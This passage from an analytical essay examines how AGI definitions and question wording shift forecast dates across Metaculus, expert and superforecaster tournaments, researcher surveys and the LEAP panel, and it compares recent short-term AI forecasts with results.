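A cleaner test would ask the same people the general question with and without the model car. A 2022 forecasting tournament came close to this. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* that the tournament kept the general question's other three conditions and replaced the model car with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The participants included superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and experts on AI and other risks.

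The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. At the time, the Metaculus median for the version with the robot was 2040. Removing the robot can't have made the task harder, so the later dates must come mostly from who was answering. The experts and superforecasters answered identical questions, but their medians were 14 years apart, more than the gap between the two Metaculus questions that month. Both groups were small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts.

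These forecasters' estimates still depended on the definition. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the economy as much as such AI would. The same group had given the four-test version a 50% chance by 2060. The need for robots may explain part of the difference, since human labour includes physical work such as roofing and nursing. But even if all jobs were desk jobs, replacing every worker cheaply would be much harder than passing four tests.

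The superforecasters' answers also varied with the wording. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, nearly the same period.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect of wording comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median forecast was 2047. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers, and their median forecast was 2116.

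Both definitions include physical work, so robots can't explain the 69-year difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The difference is also hard to justify logically, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task by 2047, it should be possible to build a machine for any occupation by then. When they read "occupation", the respondents may have imagined something other than a set of tasks, such as a whole job with all its unexpected problems.

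Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey defined full automation only by whether such machines could be built. People might still have had deployment in mind when they answered.

Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can be asked for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, or for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. Opinions also change quickly. A year earlier, the median forecast had been 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation.

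AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* recommends against quoting a single median. It combines the survey's questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, and concludes that researchers see a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### House wiring and famous mathematics problems

Questions about single tasks avoid some of these difficulties. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing several desk tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. The researchers expected AI to take until about 2040 to install the electrical wiring in a new home.

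That fits the idea that physical tasks will come later, but the researchers expected some desk tasks to take even longer. They expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 still expected this in about 2054.

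In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. The best robot model in the RoboDojo tests couldn't plug in a charger, let alone wire a house. The researchers had expected the wiring about ten years before the mathematics. This is only one pair of tasks, but it suggests that experts are poor at predicting the gap between physical and desk abilities, and estimating the effect of a robot condition requires knowing that gap.

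### A median of 2050 with no physical tasks

If physical tasks were the main reason AGI forecasts are late, forecasts for a definition without them should be early. Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are a good test of this. The panel regularly surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

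In this survey, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

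The often-quoted date of 2050 is therefore conditional. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Leaving out physical work shortened the task list, but the other parts of this definition are very demanding. The human baseline is a top professional, and the system must qualify in every occupation. A system that beats the best lawyers, accountants and programmers at everything they do on a computer still isn't AGI by this definition if it can do only 85% of a school counsellor's non-physical tasks.

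Asking what the panel will agree on may add further delay, since a sceptical majority could refuse to agree for years after a system met the standard. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, raised a related problem with an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios. A forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario hasn't said how likely the scenario is.

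The medians for all these definitions don't line up with how much physical work they include:

| Forecast | Physical work in the definition | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general (March 2026) | None | About April 2028 |
| Metaculus, general (March 2026) | One model car | September 2032 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | None | 2046 |
| Grace and colleagues, every task (2023) | All of it | 2047 |
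| LEAP, superforecasters (2026) | None | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, experts (2026) | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | None | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation (2023) | All of it | 2116 |

These forecasts come from different people and years, so the table can't show how much a robot requirement alone would move a forecast. But it does suggest that readers can't reliably tell from an AGI date whether the forecaster was counting physical tasks.

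### How much disagreement comes from definitions

Nobody has measured what share of the disagreement about AGI dates comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction sites and mathematical models for RAND and concluded that definitions explain only some of it. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

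People often confuse the date when a system first has some capability with the dates when it is widely used and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also differ because prediction sites need conditions that someone can check. These conditions are usually narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes the sites' dates earlier.

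Other disagreements would remain if everyone used one definition. Sarma and colleagues identify three questions behind them:

- whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI, or researchers need new methods
- how quickly capable systems will spread through the economy
- how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level, especially if it can do AI research itself

LEAP gives some idea of how large these disagreements are, because its panelists all answer the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Little of that disagreement can be due to definitions, since the wording was identical, although two people can still read the same words differently.

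Forecasts can also differ widely when they all leave out manual work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI would outperform experts at virtually all white-collar tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development. LEAP's definition leaves out manual work too, yet the dates are about two decades apart. Some of that gap comes from other differences in definition, because LEAP also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the panel's agreement. Lifland and colleagues also had six more months of evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. But much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development, and changing the list of physical tasks would not settle that.

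### How forecasts have fared since 2025

No one can yet check a forecast of AGI itself against an agreed result, but earlier predictions aren't reassuring. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They also describe a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when the forecast is made, though the evidence for it is limited. The 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 and LEAP's forecast of 2050 were both 24 years away when researchers collected them.

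Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and most of those made since 2025 were too slow.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
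| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and most of the results are from Todd. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

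These errors are a reason to expect AGI sooner than the older surveys suggest, at least under definitions that resemble the tests. They are much weaker evidence about definitions that include robots, because the table covers only desk tasks. If forecasters predicted dates that were too late for desk tasks but about right for physical ones, correcting the error would widen the gap between the forecast dates for AGI with and without robots.

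Accurate benchmark forecasts don't necessarily mean accurate AGI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as others did. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away if they believe the benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires.

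### When the target is close

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that differences between definitions matter more as AGI gets nearer. Hardly anyone's plans depend on whether AGI is 50 or 55 years away, but if it is two years away under one definition and seven under another, a government that has promised to act when AGI arrives needs to know which definition it meant. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

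The Metaculus dates only partly fit this point. The gap between the forecast dates for the two questions shrank from about 12 years in October 2022 to about four and a half in March 2026. But on both occasions, the general system was forecast to be about three times as far away as the weak one. The weak date is now close enough to fall within a government's term or the period a business plan covers.

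Definitions matter most when a system meets some of them but not others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Toby Walsh disagreed about whether AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, even though the model was already on sale and they could judge it without forecasting anything.
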